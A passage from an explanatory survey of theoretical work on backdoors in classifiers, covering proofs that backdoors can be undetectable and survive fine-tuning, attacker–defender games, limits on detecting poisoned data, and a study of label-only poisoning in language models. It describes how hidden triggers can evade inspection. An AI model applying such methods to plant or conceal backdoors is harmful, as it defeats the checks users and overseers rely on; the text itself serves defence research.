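must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem grows. The ROC AUC of every efficient detector is then practically 0.5.

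The definition depends on the honest algorithm, so a backdoor can be undetectable among models trained one way and obvious among models trained another. It also implies that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data, because otherwise an accuracy test would distinguish them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove three guarantees, which differ in what the detector may examine:

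| Models | What the detector may use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, from any training procedure | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features | Full description of the model, and the training data | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Full description of the model, and the training data | Sparse PCA is hard, which follows from the hardness of planted clique |

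One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and they underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In sparse PCA, the task is to find a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, and in planted clique it is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but an efficient detector for a backdoor would refute the hardness assumption behind that backdoor.

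### Undetectability in ordinary networks

The guarantee for query access covers every kind of classifier, including large neural networks. It applies most directly to a model behind an online service, where users see only the model's answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even given the backdoored model's full description. Any trigger that Neural Cleanse found in such a model would therefore work just as well on the original. But the theorem doesn't cover how the weights look, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the added mechanism from someone who inspects the network, so a defender with the model file might notice it.

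The guarantees for full access are much stronger, because they rule out every efficient test of the weights, including spectral methods and classifiers trained on reference models. But they are for models whose hidden layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. Ordinary networks have many layers, and gradient descent changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor in the initial random weights could survive such training.

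They did prove a related result about fine-tuning, which a cautious customer might use to try to destroy a backdoor. Anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. With this conversion, the backdoors that are undetectable from queries can survive fine-tuning. But a customer might become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

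Seeing triggered inputs for the query-access backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key produce new ones. But with the full-access backdoor for random Fourier features, a single triggered input reveals enough to trigger the backdoor on any other input. A defender who caught such an input could confirm the attack, even though no inspection of the model would have revealed it.

These backdoors also limit what anyone can learn by testing a classifier for adversarial examples. The change that triggers the full-access backdoor can be much smaller than an ordinary adversarial change. For inputs with d numbers, a typical input is about √d from the classifier's boundary, while the trigger requires a change of only a small power of d, such as d^0.25. If d is 10,000 and we ignore constant factors, these distances are 100 and 10. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples,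 and someone planted a backdoor that was undetectable relative to that method. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for protection that doesn't require detection. One option is to run the classifier on many copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average its answers. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, the original and triggered inputs get almost the same average. More noise protects against larger triggers but lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger change. Another option is to require proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the full-access attacks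 tamper only with those.

### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

Detection may be easier if the defender can wait for a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this setting through a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
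2. Chance selects the trigger x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on x*, so that f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with a probability of 50% each, and has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

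The random trigger in step 2 is essential. Suppose every function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If attackers knew x* before they chose f, they could remove a backdoor instead of planting one, by picking an f that returns 1 on x* and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one special input, along with an apparently unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

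Because of this condition, a proof in the game that a class is defendable doesn't automatically cover a backdoor like the yellow square on a stop sign. The attacker chooses that trigger, and a triggered image isn't a random draw from ordinary traffic scenes.

### VC dimension and the limits of defence

If computing time doesn't matter, the outcome of the game depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the largest number of points on which functions in F can produce every possible combination of outputs. For example, the functions that output 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for the rest have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either output, but no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, the VC dimension is 3.

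A low VC dimension means that a function's answers on some inputs constrain its answers on others. The defender can use this as follows:

1. Draw a sample of inputs and record the given function's answers.
2. From this sample alone, predict the answer on the suspect input.
3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

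The sample must be large enough for a good prediction but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker altered. Christiano and colleagues sample about m = 1/(5ε) inputs, where ε is the fraction the attacker may alter. With VC dimension d and enough votes, they prove that the defender wins with probability at least about 1 − 3d/m. If d = 100 and the attacker may alter one input in a million, m is 200,000 and the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. If the attacker may alter one input in a thousand, m is only 200 and the formula guarantees nothing.

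No other strategy can do much better. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε) ),

where Θ stands for a constant factor. If the class can produce every combination of answers on d points, an attacker can change the answer on one of them, and the answers on the rest reveal nothing about the change. Reliable defence is therefore possible only if ε is far below 1/d.

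This condition is demanding for neural networks because their VC dimension grows with the number of weights. If the VC dimension were ten million, the theorem would guarantee a reliable defence only when the backdoor affected far fewer than one in ten million inputs. A rare trigger could meet this condition, but the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. The theorem also describes the hardest functions in a class, so a typical trained network might be easier to defend.

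### What a fast defender can protect

Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender, meaning one that finishes in polynomial time, is possible for every class of functions that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. For such a class, a fast algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, find a function that rarely disagrees with it. The defender uses this algorithm to make the predictions in the voting strategy.

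The converse is false, at least if programs may call a shared random function. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that a fast defender can protect but no fast algorithm can learn. They conjecture that similar classes exist without the shared function if one-way functions exist.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches.

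Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may alter only one in 2^40 inputs, or about one in a trillion. One in 2^k random inputs reaches a given leaf at depth k. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on at least one in 2^(a+b) inputs. So a + b is at least 40, and one of the two leaves must be at least 20 levels deep. In the original tree, at most

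1,000 / 2^20 ≈ 0.1%

of random inputs go that deep. A defender who rejects inputs at depth 20 or more therefore raises a false alarm on at most 0.1% of random inputs and misses at most 0.1% of triggers.

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, at the other extreme, can represent any computation that finishes in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for these circuits, even if the attacker changes the answer on just one input. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such a scrambler from well-studied assumptions.

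Neural networks can simulate Boolean circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence can protect every network. But the attacker in the proof also chooses the original function, which is a scrambled program whose outputs look random. The theorem does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this way in a network trained to recognise traffic signs. Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

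A defender may also try to correct a model's answers without deciding whether they are wrong. According to Christiano and colleagues, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) built efficient methods that do this for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, using only queries to the suspect model. These functions are again much simpler than those a modern network computes.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

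Pichler and colleagues prove that no single detector can work for all data and all attackers. Their proof doesn't rely on cryptography, so unlimited computing time would not help.

They describe each training example as a random draw. Clean examples come from a distribution P0, and in a poisoned dataset some examples come from another distribution, Pb. The detector has to decide whether the dataset contains poison. Pichler and colleagues consider four levels of information:

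- the trained model and some clean examples;
- the training data and some clean examples;
- the training data and the exact distribution P0;
- the training data and both distributions.

An impossibility result at one level also applies to the levels above it in the list, where the detector knows less.

The difference between P0 and Pb matters at every level. Pichler and colleagues measure it using total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. If a dataset contains ten poisoned examples on average and the distance is 0.01, even a detector that knows both distributions is wrong at least 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

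Their main theorem concerns detectors that know P0 but not Pb. A universal detector must keep its error probability at or below α for every pair of distributions whose distance is at least 1 − β. If there are K possible training examples, this requires a training set of size

N ≥ −L/2 + √( L²/4 + (βK − 1) · L ), where L = ln( 1/(2α) ).

If each example consists of ten yes-or-no answers, K is 1,024, and with β = 0.1 and α = 5% the dataset needs at least 15 examples. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, K is 256^3072, and with the same β and α the dataset would need more than 10^3698 examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

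Even very different distributions can be hard to distinguish. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a million values, while an attacker draws from a secret subset of 100,000 of them. The total variation distance is 0.9, but ten examples from the subset look just like ten from the whole million. Repeated values would expose the attacker only in a much larger dataset.

Real attacks seldom look like this. For example, stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" almost never occur in clean data. If the clean and poisoned distributions have no examples in common, β is 0 and the theorem does not rule out detection, at least for someone who knows P0. The theorem also allows any Pb, whether or not the poisoned examples would create a working backdoor.

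Pichler and colleagues conclude that every successful detector must assume something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that triggers are small. If the possible distributions are restricted enough, defenders can learn to recognise data that don't come from P0, and detecting poison becomes equivalent to the classical problem of choosing between two known distributions.

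### Backdoors that attackers plant only through labels

In the proofs of undetectability, attackers choose the random numbers or the function itself, which gives them more control than they had in most of the experiments. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether attackers who can only poison training data could plant a secret rule for recognising triggers, one that a defender cannot reconstruct.

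Kaneko proves that attackers cannot build a working backdoor on a rule that is too hard for defenders to learn, if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Training on those examples is itself a way to learn the rule, so a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover a rule that is about as accurate. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's training will fail to learn it too, and the backdoor won't work.

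In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared two kinds of rule that depend on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result is consistent with the earlier impossibility proofs, in which the attacker can act through channels other than labels. The result doesn't cover direct changes to the weights or poisoned inputs that the attacker optimised for a secret key.

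It also concerns reconstruction, not detection, and assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Someone who has just downloaded a model normally has none. Trigger inversion can supply some, but its labels may be wrong. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the defender's theoretical sample requirement rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 4.

In Kaneko's experiments, labels from an existing inversion method were good enough for rules of moderate complexity, but the number of extra examples grew as the rules became more complex.
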